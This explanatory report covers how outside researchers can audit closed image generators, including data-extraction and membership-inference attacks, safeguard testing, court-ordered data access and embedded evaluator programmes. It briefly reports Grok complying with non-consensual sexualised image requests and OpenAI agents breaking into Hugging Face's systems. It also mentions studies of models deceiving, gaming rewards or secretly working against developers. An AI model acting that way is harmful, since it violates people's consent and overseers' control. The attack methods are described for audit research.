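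An EU ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery applies from 2 December 2026. The ban gives regulators more reason to ask developers for evidence that their safeguards work.

Researchers can lawfully test some of the components. For 4o image generation, OpenAI built a classifier that sorts uploaded photographs by whether they show a realistic adult, a realistic child or neither. It recognised 97% of the 1,113 pictures of children in OpenAI's test and missed about 33. About one in five of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. An outside laboratory with access to the classifier could repeat this test on ordinary family photographs. This would measure how well the classifier recognises children, but not what the generator could draw.

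OpenAI also lists a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. Checking the classifier's accuracy requires illegal images, so only organizations legally authorized to hold such images can test it.

Dangerous instructions pose a similar problem. Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine pictures intended to help a novice make substances such as toxins. In limited cases, the expert found them accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI then added a monitor to block such pictures. It tested the monitor on 772 of them and reported performance comparable to that of its text monitor, but did not give the rates. Independent researchers cannot responsibly publish a replication. They could also lose their accounts for attempting one, because OpenAI suspends some users who show a pattern of biological misuse.

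### Claimed fixes tested from outside

According to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026), the British security company Mindgard reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT had produced sexualised and graphically violent images that appeared to break OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI said it had acted on the findings. Checking whether a fix has worked takes more evidence than finding a failure, as the controversy over Grok's sexualised images showed earlier that year.

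On 14 January 2026, the social network X announced technical measures to stop its Grok account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Reuters then tested the Grok chatbot. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, telling the chatbot that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 late in the month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined the same or nearly the same requests from Reuters.

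Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was producing fewer such pictures. X's announcement concerned that account, so it may have been largely accurate, but readers would have been wrong to conclude that Grok no longer made these pictures. Testing only the public account would have missed the problem, just as testing only ChatGPT can miss what OpenAI's API does.

Grok's compliance rate fell from 82% to 67% in the second round of requests, but this does not establish that Grok was improving. The drop was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17, so chance could explain it. The reporters' requests may also have differed between the rounds. With 200 requests in each round, the margin would have been about 8 points and the same drop would have been convincing.

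Reuters did not need access to the model to show that the problem persisted, but confirming a successful repair would have been much harder. Even if Grok had refused all 43 requests in the second round, it could still have been fulfilling about 7% of similar requests. Reuters also could not have told from the refusals whether xAI had retrained the model or placed a new filter in front of it.

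## Whether a work was in the training data or is stored in the model

Orla Venn could make three claims about a company's generator: that her paintings were in its training data, that it can reproduce one of them, and that they influenced a particular picture it made. Even if the generator was trained on her paintings, it may not be able to reproduce any of them, and they may not have influenced that picture. Her work can also strongly influence a picture that doesn't match any of her paintings.

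### Getting training images back out

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, showed that Stable Diffusion can return some of its training images almost exactly. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, because models are more likely to memorise duplicates, and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures. If at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected memorisation and compared those pictures with the training image. They counted an image as extracted if

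$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}\;\le\;0.15$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the pixel values of the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $d$ is the number of values. By this standard they extracted 94 images, and judging by eye raised the total to 109. More than half were photographs of a recognisable person.

The researchers could generate the pictures with only black-box access, but they needed the training data to choose the captions and confirm the copies. Someone with an API key could still look for prompts that keep returning the same picture, but repetition alone doesn't prove memorisation. Chen and colleagues got nearly identical pictures from an unsuitable training objective. A small pixel distance between two pictures doesn't prove copying either. When Nasr and colleagues applied a strict distance limit to models trained on tiny pictures, nearly all the apparent copies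 were plain blue skies or green landscapes. A convincing match needs details that two pictures would not share by chance.

The team, which included Google researchers, also tested the unreleased Imagen and extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images they tried. This rate is much higher than Stable Diffusion's, but the two are only loosely comparable because the Stable Diffusion test went much further down the list of duplicates. In a more comparable test, which used the most unusual training images, the researchers extracted 3 of 500 from Imagen and none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. They attributed the difference to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller dataset. Outsiders could not have repeated either Imagen test even with an API, because they didn't have the captions.

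### Where a memorised image is stored

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, tried to trace memorised images to single neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They started from 500 prompts known to bring back training images. With such a prompt, the first denoising step goes much the same way whatever the starting noise, and they used this consistency to measure memorisation. They then looked for neurons in the cross-attention value layers that behaved unusually, using the score

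$$z = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation on the memorised prompt, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation on ordinary prompts. The program, NeMo, switches off the neurons with the most extreme scores and adds more until the first denoising step varies normally. It then switches neurons back on, by layer and then singly, and leaves off only those it needs to. Often a single neuron was enough to stop the copying.

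*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), to which all five of the NeMo researchers contributed, showed that the images were still in the model. The researchers used gradients to adjust the vectors that represent the prompt until the edited model drew the memorised image. The table shows how many of the memorised images each model could reproduce in at least one of ten attempts. Wanda is another method that removes selected weights.

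| Model | Original prompt | Adjusted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98% | Not needed |
| After NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| After erasure with ESD | Not given | 98% |
| After retraining all weights against adjusted vectors | Not given | 2% |

A search like this could in principle make a model produce an image it had never stored, which was the weakness in some of Lu and colleagues' tests of concept erasure. Kowalczuk and colleagues checked for this and found that the same 50-step search recovered almost none of the images the model had not memorised. Reproducing an arbitrary image reliably took more than 500 steps. Their results are therefore good evidence that the edits had left the images in the weights.

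They also searched for one image from 100 random starting points. Every search succeeded, and the resulting activations differed from one another about as much as those from prompts for different images did. The neurons that NeMo finds are therefore better described as part of how one prompt produces the image than as the place where the model stores it. Hintersdorf and colleagues partly anticipated this, writing that the neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the denoiser carry it out. The cause of the copying is still disputed, and *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) points to the text encoder's vectors.

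An API accepts words but not adjusted vectors, so outsiders could not run this search on a closed generator.

### Recognising images the model has seen

Nobody has managed to extract most training images, so researchers also look for weaker traces. Membership inference tests whether a particular image was in the training data, using the fact that training lowers a model's error on the images it sees. For a diffusion model, the researcher adds known noise $\epsilon$ to the image and measures how badly the model predicts it:

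$$L(x,t) = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is image $x$ with noise at level $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction. The simplest test labels an image "seen" if the error is below a threshold. But some images produce a low error even in models that weren't trained on them, so Nasr and colleagues also trained 16 comparison models, each on a random half of a collection of tiny images. For each image, they then checked whether the error looked more like that of models trained on it or of models that weren't. At a well-chosen noise level, this test identified 71% of the training images and wrongly flagged 1% of the others.

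Large generators are harder to test. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) found that identifying training images became harder as the training set grew, and few people can afford to train 16 comparison models the size of Stable Diffusion.

Even the 71% test can be wrong about most of the images it flags. If half of the images a researcher checks were in the training data, a flagged image has a 98.6% chance of having been there. If only one in 1,000 was, the chance is

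$$\frac{0.71 \times 0.001}{0.71 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 6.6\%$$

Dataset inference reduces this problem by testing a whole collection at once. A researcher could compare the average score of Venn's 400 paintings with that of paintings the model can't have seen, such as those she made after its release. But the two groups have to be alike in every other way. If she had since moved from harbours to portraits, the scores might differ for that reason alone.

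Both methods need the model's error or its probabilities for an image the researcher supplies, so API users can't run them.

### Leakage from autoregressive and diffusion models

*Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, by Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), compares how much the two families of generators reveal about their training images. For most of the autoregressive models, the test measures how much more probable an image's tokens become when the correct label is added to the model's input. The second column of figures shows how many images are needed to establish that a collection was in the training data.

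| Model | Training images recognised, with 1% false alarms | Images needed for dataset inference | Training images extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR, smallest (310 million weights) | 3.05% | 100 | 0 |
| VAR, largest (2.1 billion weights) | 94.57% | 4 | 698 |
| RAR, largest | 49.80% | 8 | 36 |
| MAR, largest | 3.40% | 300 | 5 |
| Diffusion models | 6.38% at most | At least 200 | Not tested |

VAR predicts a picture at increasing scales, and RAR predicts it one token at a time. MAR is an autoregressive model that uses a small diffusion module to produce continuous tokens. The researchers concluded that autoregressive models leak far more about their training data than diffusion models of similar quality, and suggested that this is partly because autoregressive models output probabilities directly and each token provides more evidence.

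The conclusion holds for the largest VAR and RAR models but not for every model in the table. MAR did no worse than the diffusion models on the first two measures, and the smallest VAR model was hard to test one image at a time. The share of training images recognised rose steeply from the smallest VAR model to the largest. Using different tests for autoregressive and diffusion models could also have exaggerated the gap between them, so the researchers ran one simple error-based test on both. It beat guessing only on the autoregressive models, so the specialised tests probably don't explain the whole gap.

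The extraction figures are harder to compare. Kowalczuk and colleagues compare the 698 images they extracted with 50 from earlier work on diffusion models. But Nasr and colleagues extracted 94 images from Stable Diffusion, and the 50 are those they could identify without any false positives. Stable Diffusion also has less than half as many weights as the largest VAR model. The attacks differ too, since Nasr and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion only a caption, whereas the attack on VAR supplies the first tokens of the training image for the model to complete. Anyone running the VAR attack must therefore already have the image, so it is better suited to a painter checking for her own work than to someone trying to steal images.

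All the autoregressive models in the comparison generate images from category labels instead of written prompts, so the figures can't be applied to ChatGPT Images. Whether it is likely to leak more or less also depends on its undisclosed design. If Lin and colleagues are right that GPT-4o image generation predicts pictures at increasing scales, it resembles VAR, which leaks the most of any model in the table. If Yan and colleagues are right that it uses continuous tokens and a diffusion decoder, it has more in common with MAR.

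API users can't supply image tokens, but they can upload part of a painting and ask the system to complete it. If the system accurately restored a distinctive part they had hidden, this would be strong evidence that the model had trained on the painting.

### Tracing a picture to the images behind it

Data attribution means identifying which training images most influenced a given picture. The direct test would be to retrain the generator without a particular artist's paintings and see whether the picture changed. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Efros and colleagues, 2023) explains that doing this for billions of images would take too much computation.

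To test methods for identifying which training images influenced a generated picture, researchers created cases where they already knew some of those images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a single photograph of an object, or on a few artworks in one style, then generated pictures of that object or in that style, which the added examples must have influenced. They repeated this with more than 18,000 sets of examples and made over 4 million pictures. An attribution method does well on this test if it ranks the added examples above other training images.

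Wang and colleagues tested methods that convert pictures to vectors and search for the training images closest to the generated one. Existing networks did well above chance, and further training on cases where the influential image was known improved them. But the most similar training image isn't necessarily the one that influenced the output most. The closest match to a generated harbour could be by one of Venn's imitators, even if the model learned the style mostly from Venn. Fine-tuning on one photograph for a few minutes also probably affects the model much more than that photograph would have among billions. The researchers partly addressed this by showing that their method still worked when they added 100 to 1,000 unrelated images at once.

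An outsider could compute such vectors for pictures from a closed generator, but would have no list of training images to search. Searching Venn's own catalogue instead would always turn up a closest painting, whether or not the company had trained on any of Venn's paintings.

### Copies and failures to find them

A near-copy from a closed generator is strong evidence that the model trained on the work or on a copy of it, such as a poster or a photograph on a museum's website. The researcher first has to rule out that the system searched the web or received the image as an upload. Failing to get a copy shows very little. "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" tested 350,000 images known to be in Stable Diffusion's training data and extracted 94, or about 0.027%.

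Suppose a researcher begins at even odds that a closed model trained on a painting and runs a search with that success rate. Suppose also that a model that never saw the painting would produce a convincing copy once in a million such searches. After a copy, the probability that the model trained on the painting is

$$\frac{0.00027}{0.00027 + 0.000001} \approx 99.6\%$$

If a researcher initially puts the probability that a work was in the training data at 50%, a failed search lowers it only to 49.99%. Even if searches succeeded 2.3% of the time, as they did for Imagen's most duplicated images, a failure would lower it only to about 49.4%.

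A recognisable subject is weaker evidence than a copy that a particular image was in the training data. Stable Diffusion can generate a recognisable Barack Obama, but Nasr and colleagues did not count one such picture as memorised because it was not close to any particular training image. Similarly, a generated Darth Vader shows that the model learned from pictures of Darth Vader, but these could have been film stills, photographs of toys or fan art.

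### What courts have made Midjourney hand over

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson, and Warner Bros. sued in September. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) noted that these suits focus on what the generator produces, while most earlier ones focused on training. In the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a court filing, the studios also said there was "no question" that Midjourney had copied their works for training, because otherwise it could not generate so many infringing images. That is a good argument that Midjourney trained on pictures of their characters, but a much weaker argument that it trained on any particular film or still. Midjourney argues that training on publicly available copyrighted material is fair use, according to The Indian Express'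 *AI copyright battle*.

Midjourney also asked for every prompt the studios had tried, including those that produced nothing infringing. The court refused on 15 June 2026, as Tushnet reported in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026). The failed prompts would not have weakened the evidence that Midjourney can draw Darth Vader, but without them nobody can work out how many attempts the studios needed. Two orders in August address how often ordinary customers get such pictures. According to Twigger's *Verifiable Sampling for AI Prompts and Outputs*, one sets out how to take a statistical sample of subscribers' private prompts and pictures, and the other covers the production of public ones.

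On 29 September 2026 the court approved a procedure for giving the studios access to Midjourney's training data. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), Midjourney must copy all the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into cloud storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control. The copy must include captions and metadata. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that Midjourney has left nothing out, and the studios can question that person.

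The experts can search these files for particular film stills and count the duplicates. The search would settle whether a work was in the data Midjourney handed over, and the counts would help them choose prompts for an extraction test like Nasr and colleagues'. PayAuthors' list of what Midjourney must hand over does not include the models' weights, and without them the experts can't measure the model's error on a still or search for one with adjusted vectors. The order gives other researchers no access.

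A group of artists who had sued Midjourney earlier asked for all its training datasets. Midjourney objected to producing any that didn't come from LAION, the organisation behind several large public collections of image links. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025) upheld the objection because the artists' copyright claims covered only works in the LAION collections. The artists had also accused Midjourney of profiting from imitations of their styles, but the judge held that this claim required comparing their works with Midjourney's pictures, and did not see how the training data was relevant to it. She allowed the artists to ask again if they could show concretely how the contents of the other datasets would help them answer a fair-use defence.

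## What researcher access would have to provide

The access researchers need depends on their question, and some questions require much less than a copy of the weights. The studios' experts can search Midjourney's training files for a particular film still, but those files would not help explain why ChatGPT refused a prompt.

| Question | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| Which part of the system blocked or changed a request? | A log entry from each layer, and the rewritten prompt |
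| Can the generator still produce a concept? | Supervised runs with the filters and the rewriting off, and permission to fine-tune |
| Where does the model represent a concept? | Activations, and interventions at named layers |
| Did the developer change the weights, and how? | The versions from before and after |
| Did the developer filter the training data? | Searchable training records, including what the filter removed |
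| Will another team get the same result? | Fixed versions of every part of the system, and the random seeds |

### What each question requires

A researcher with the right logs can find out what blocked a request without inspecting the model. A useful log entry would record the prompt the researcher sent, the prompt the generator received, each check's decision, and whether the generator ran. Suppose a researcher asks 100 times for a harbour by the invented painter Orla Venn and never sees her style. The log might show that a check stopped 60 requests, the rewriter deleted her name from 25, and 15 reached the generator with the name intact. Only those 15 are evidence about the generator. Developers worried that detailed logs would teach attackers how to word a forbidden request could release only the totals for each layer, which would be enough here.

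With the filters and the rewriter off, all 100 requests would reach the generator. A generator that doesn't respond to Venn's name may still be able to reproduce her style, so the researcher also needs to try to restore it by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues say fine-tuning needs at least "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any process on a model but not copy its weights. The developer has to supervise these runs because some unfiltered pictures may be harmful. Generating illegal pictures is still unlawful under supervision.

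To locate a concept, the researcher has to specify where in the model to read or change a value. Prakash and colleagues' toolkit takes this location as a path through the model, down to the layer, block, head and denoising step. A developer could protect its design by replacing the real names with labels such as "block 17". The researcher could still establish that overwriting block 17 removes Venn's style, but couldn't tell whether block 17 uses the prompt or only processes the picture.

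To establish that the developer changed the weights, an inspector needs only a fingerprint of each version, a short code computed from the whole file that changes if a single weight does. To learn what the developer changed, the inspector has to subtract one version from the other:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}}$$

In the earlier example of concept editing, the edit changed the row $(6, 2)$ to $(4, 2)$, so $\Delta W = (-2, 0)$. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by the vector for "Venn", $(1, 0)$, gives −2, and multiplying it by the vector for "harbour", $(0, 1)$, gives 0. An inspector could compute the size of $\Delta W c$ for the names of 10,000 painters and see whether Venn's stands out. If it does, the developer probably made an edit aimed at her, though this doesn't show that the edit worked. The calculation also requires a matrix that acts directly on the prompt's words, and a plain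 autoregressive generator may not have one separate from its picture processing.

Training records have to be searchable by picture as well as by caption, because a poster of a Venn painting may not carry her name. The inspector should first test the search, for instance by cropping and recompressing 50 pictures known to be in the collection and searching for the altered copies. If the search finds 45, it misses about one in ten. If the data contained three copies of her paintings, such a search would miss all three only once in 1,000 tries, provided the misses were independent. The inspector also needs the list of what the filter removed. Without it, the inspector can't tell whether a collection has no Venns because the filter removed them or because the company never collected any. Someone must then connect the records to the model, for instance through a log of the files read during training,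 because the final weights aren't proof of what the model was trained on.

For a result to be repeatable, the developer would have to fix the versions of the rewriter, the checks and the decoder as well as the generator, and keep old versions available. OpenAI plans to remove gpt-image-2 from its API after less than ten months, but it could keep a copy for supervised tests without selling access. With each supervised test, the developer could return the kind of run record that Prakash and colleagues' toolkit produces. Even with the same seed, a second team should expect a very close match rather than an identical file, because different chips round numbers slightly differently.

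### Running researchers' code on a hosted model

Software already lets researchers read and change open models on someone else's computer. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming library, NNsight, and a service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared machines.

The researcher writes a short program that names points in the network and states what to read or change there. NNsight first records the operations as an "intervention graph", in which some links carry values out of the model into the researcher's calculation and others carry results back in. The links can't form a loop. For example, a researcher can't read layer 20 and use the result to change layer 5 in the same pass, because layer 20 depends on layer 5. NNsight sends the graph as a text file to NDIF, which runs it together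 with the model's normal calculation and returns only the values the researcher marked to save.

In one example, the program sets three neurons in a middle layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B to 10 while the model reads "The truth is the". This makes the model invert its meaning, producing, for instance, "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes three lines of code, and one extra setting sends it to NDIF. Basu and colleagues' tracing experiments used the same kind of intervention, copying activations from one run of Stable Diffusion into another. Prakash and colleagues list diffusion models among those NNsight can handle.

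Researchers can save a great deal of money by sharing one loaded model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues noted that just running a language model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of GPU memory. They also reviewed 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on a standard test of knowledge, although much better open models were available. They suspected that cost and engineering were partly to blame. A good hosted service could therefore be more useful to an academic group without large machines than permission to download the weights.

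NDIF has no reason to stop users from saving weights or activations, because the weights are public, but a company with a closed generator would have to stop them. One of the larger layers in the first Stable Diffusion produces 320 activations at each of 4,096 positions. At 16 bits each, that is about 21 million bits per denoising step, or about a billion for a 50-step picture. The activations from fewer than 90 such pictures would contain as many bits as a model with 5.6 billion 16-bit weights. Not all of those bits would help someone steal the model, but an interface that returned raw activations freely would give a thief ample opportunity.

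The developer could return only short results, such as how often the style disappeared. This makes errors harder to find, since a researcher who can't see the activations may not notice that the program read the wrong layer. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal that would help, in which auditors develop their tests with full access to mock versions of the model and data, then submit the tests to run on the real ones. They also think the developer needs a way to object to particular requests and have someone settle the dispute. They say that designing an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure is an open research problem.

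### Secure rooms and enclaves

A secure room lets inspectors study a model on the developer's premises and machines without taking model files away. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. The arrangement suits exploratory work, because an inspector who sees an odd picture can look at the activations behind it and try something else at once. Inspectors could still disclose what they learn, so companies rely on confidentiality agreements, as they do for their own staff.

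Time on site can be the main limit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) described an outside investigation of OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Three researchers had two days on site at first and six days in total after later visits. They had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Testing a generator for one painter's style involves far less material, but running the fine-tuning and judging thousands of pictures could still take weeks.

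An enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. It can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that gives the fingerprints of the program and files it loaded. The developer would load its weights, the researcher would load a test program and prompts, and both would agree beforehand on what information could leave the enclave. The researcher would never see the weights, and the developer couldn't correct the outputs in advance because it would never see the prompts.

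Recent data-centre GPUs can run a model inside a secure enclave, with some loss of speed. Companies use this to run models on confidential data, but it is not yet an established way to inspect the models themselves. Security researchers have broken several enclave designs, and physical access to the machine gives an attacker an advantage. If the developer owns the machine, the researcher's prompts are therefore more exposed than the developer's model. A neutral host would be safer for both sides.

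### Proving which model answered

Inspectors may test one version of a generator while customers use another. To rule this out, a developer can publish a commitment to its weights, $c = H(W, r)$, where $H$ is a fingerprint function, $W$ the weights and $r$ a secret random number. The commitment reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the developer can't later claim that it covered different ones. With each picture $y$, made from prompt $x$ and seed $s$, the developer could then supply a zero-knowledge proof that it knows some $W$ and $r$ for which

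$$H(W, r) = c \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = G_W(x, s)$$

where $G_W$ is the generator with weights $W$. Anyone can check the proof without learning $W$. Such a proof establishes which weights made the picture, but it contains no information about what else those weights could draw. Producing it also takes far more computation than making the picture, because it has to cover every multiplication in every denoising step. Researchers have built such systems for neural networks, but they remain too expensive for a service that makes billions of pictures a week.

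Spot checks would be much cheaper. The developer would record the seed and fingerprint for every request, and inspectors in a secure room would rerun a random sample with the committed weights. If the developer answered a fraction $f$ of requests with some other model, the chance that $n$ checks would catch at least one substitution is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If a fraction $f = 0.01$ of the log entries are false and inspectors check $n = 300$ entries at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. The inspectors need an independent record of the pictures customers received, because otherwise the developer could falsify both the picture and the log.

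| Means | Cost | Leakage risk | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote execution | Shared machines, and staff to maintain the interface | High if raw values can leave, low if only short results can | Working for open models |
| Secure room | Inspectors' time, travel and supervision | Mainly through people | Normal in other industries, in early use at AI companies |
| Enclave | Special hardware and some loss of speed | Flaws in the hardware | On sale for running models, little used for inspecting them |
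| Zero-knowledge proof | Far more computation per picture | Very low | Research systems |

### A protocol for an erased style

Suppose a company announces that version 2 of its diffusion generator "can no longer imitate Orla Venn", and a court appoints a team to check. The numbers in this example are invented.

The team and the company first agree on what counts as an imitation. Judges who don't know where a picture came from compare it with works by Venn and five similar painters, then choose one of the six painters or "none". The company supplies fingerprints of versions 1 and 2, and the team spot-checks that customers receive version 2.

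A search of the training records finds 380 of Venn's 400 paintings. The company made version 2 by editing version 1, so the claim can only mean that the company removed her style after training.

Next the team writes 200 prompts. Some name the painter, some misspell her name, and others describe her way of painting water without naming her. The team generates five pictures from each prompt in three conditions, and another 1,000 pictures from harbour prompts that don't name a painter or describe a style. It confirms from the logs that the prompts reach the generator unchanged when the filters are off.

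| Condition | Judged to be in Venn's style, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Version 1, filters off | 720 |
| Version 2, as customers use it | 4 |
| Version 2, filters off | 7 |
| Version 2, no painter or style in the prompt | 5 |

The last row shows how often the judges see Venn in an ordinary harbour. With the filters off, the rate for version 2 is 0.2 percentage points higher, give or take about 0.7 if the pictures are independent. The edit therefore works for prompts like these even without the filters.

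The team then tries to bring the style back. It fine-tunes a copy of version 2 on ten paintings that Venn made after the company had collected its training data, so that the test is for her style and not for memorised paintings. To compare this with styles the model has never seen, the team borrows ten paintings from each of 19 art students who have never put their work online, and fine-tunes a fresh copy on each set. Every 20 steps, each copy makes 50 pictures. After 60 steps, half the pictures from Venn's copy are in her style. The students' copies take 180 to 340 steps to reach the same point.

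If Venn's style were as new to the model as the others, each of the 20 painters would be equally likely to come first, so she would have a 5% chance of doing so by luck. With only five students, her chance would be one in six, which is too high to support an accusation. Her style might also be easier to learn. The team checks this by repeating the fine-tuning on an open model whose public training records contain none of her work. That model takes 260 steps to learn her style, in the middle of the students' range, so the head start in version 2 probably comes from something the edit left behind. It could also come from paintings by her imitators that are still in the training data, but in either case the ability is unusually easy to restore.

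Finally, the team subtracts one version's weights from the other's and finds that the company changed only the cross-attention layers. While version 2 draws from prompts that name Venn, the team replaces those layers' outputs with the ones version 1 produced for the same prompts and seeds. Her style returns in 640 of 1,000 pictures. When the copied outputs come from prompts that name no painter, it appears in 5. The unchanged layers can evidently still draw a Venn harbour when they receive the right input. However, the copied outputs also carry information about her style, so the 64% doesn't measure how much of it the unchanged layers store.

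Before starting, the team also wrote down what it would conclude from each result:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Prompts produce her style with the filters off | The generator still imitates her |
| Prompts don't, but her style returns sooner than all 19 comparisons | The company suppressed the style but didn't fully remove it |
| Prompts don't, and her style returns at an ordinary speed | No test found a trace of her style |
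| Her paintings are in the training records | The company trained on her work, whatever the other tests find |

The second and fourth apply here. The team can report that version 2 doesn't imitate Venn on ordinary prompts but that the company's claim is too strong.

The prompts, fine-tuning runs and overwriting tests on version 2 and its predecessor produce 26,000 pictures. If only one yes-or-no judgement per picture leaves the company, the results fit in about three kilobytes. The company keeps both model versions, the seeds and the pictures so that a second team can repeat the work. A developer that offered fine-tuning but no access to the activations could support every stage except the last, and the main conclusion wouldn't change.

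### What exists in late 2026

No arrangement yet offers outside researchers this set of tests on a closed image generator, although some include parts of it.

| Arrangement | Does it reach image models? | Does it reach internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No, the work concerns Claude | Partly, but the architecture is off limits |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | None of the announced tasks concerns them | Yes, for selected models |
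| Developers' researcher programmes | Sometimes, through an API | Generally not |
| US state and city laws | Some require summaries of training data | No |
| The EU's AI Act, Article 92 | Yes, above a certain scale | Yes, if the European Commission requests it |

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so METR will see the unpublished material and publish its conclusions.

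Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. Evaluators with less access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. The arrangement covers Claude, a family of language models, but if an image company copied the terms, the exclusion of architecture would rule out most experiments on specific layers.

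Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the principles OpenAI set out on 22 September include time for developers to fix problems before findings are published. That is reasonable for a dangerous flaw, but it could spoil a test of erasure, because the developer might correct the model's responses only to the prompts that failed. A report should therefore give results for both the version first tested and the repaired one.

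On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these organisations can receive model checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on the assessment. These materials cover much of what the protocol for Venn would require.

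The assessors will study other questions. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game a reward. Goodfire's project is closest to the work on open image models because it will use interpretability tools to monitor training runs, but it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

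NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the promise. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property and chooses which employees Apollo may interview, while Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the programme doesn't meet Sam Altman's commitment but welcomed it because the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. Both views are fair, but it matters more for Venn that OpenAI settles the scope with each assessor and has no duty to include a painter's complaint.

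Developers' older programmes for outside researchers mostly offer the black-box access that Casper and colleagues criticised in 2024. OpenAI has since described outside tests of GPT-5 that covered autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Some companies also give academics free API credits, which let them generate more images but not run different kinds of tests.

State and city laws in the United States don't provide the missing access. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but that rule doesn't apply to image generators. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, but it doesn't require an outside audit. California's AB 2013, as enacted in 2024, covers image generators and requires developers to post a summary of their training data. That summary is too general for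 Venn to find out whether her paintings were included.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can include image generators. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out which models count. In the Commission's summary, a model qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or pictures or video from text.

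Some older generators may fall below the threshold. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 GPU-hours. If each GPU averaged 100 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for the chips of 2022, the total was about $5.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly half the threshold. OpenAI doesn't publish how much computation it used to train ChatGPT Images, but a current generator built into a large chat model very likely exceeds the threshold.

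According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the law allows the Commission's AI Office to conduct an evaluation either to check whether a provider is meeting its obligations, when the documents the office has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from the most advanced or influential models. The first ground is more likely to apply to an image generator, and the obligations include complying with EU copyright law. An opt-out that a company ignored could therefore be relevant. A voluntary promise to erase a style would matter only if it bore on one of those obligations.

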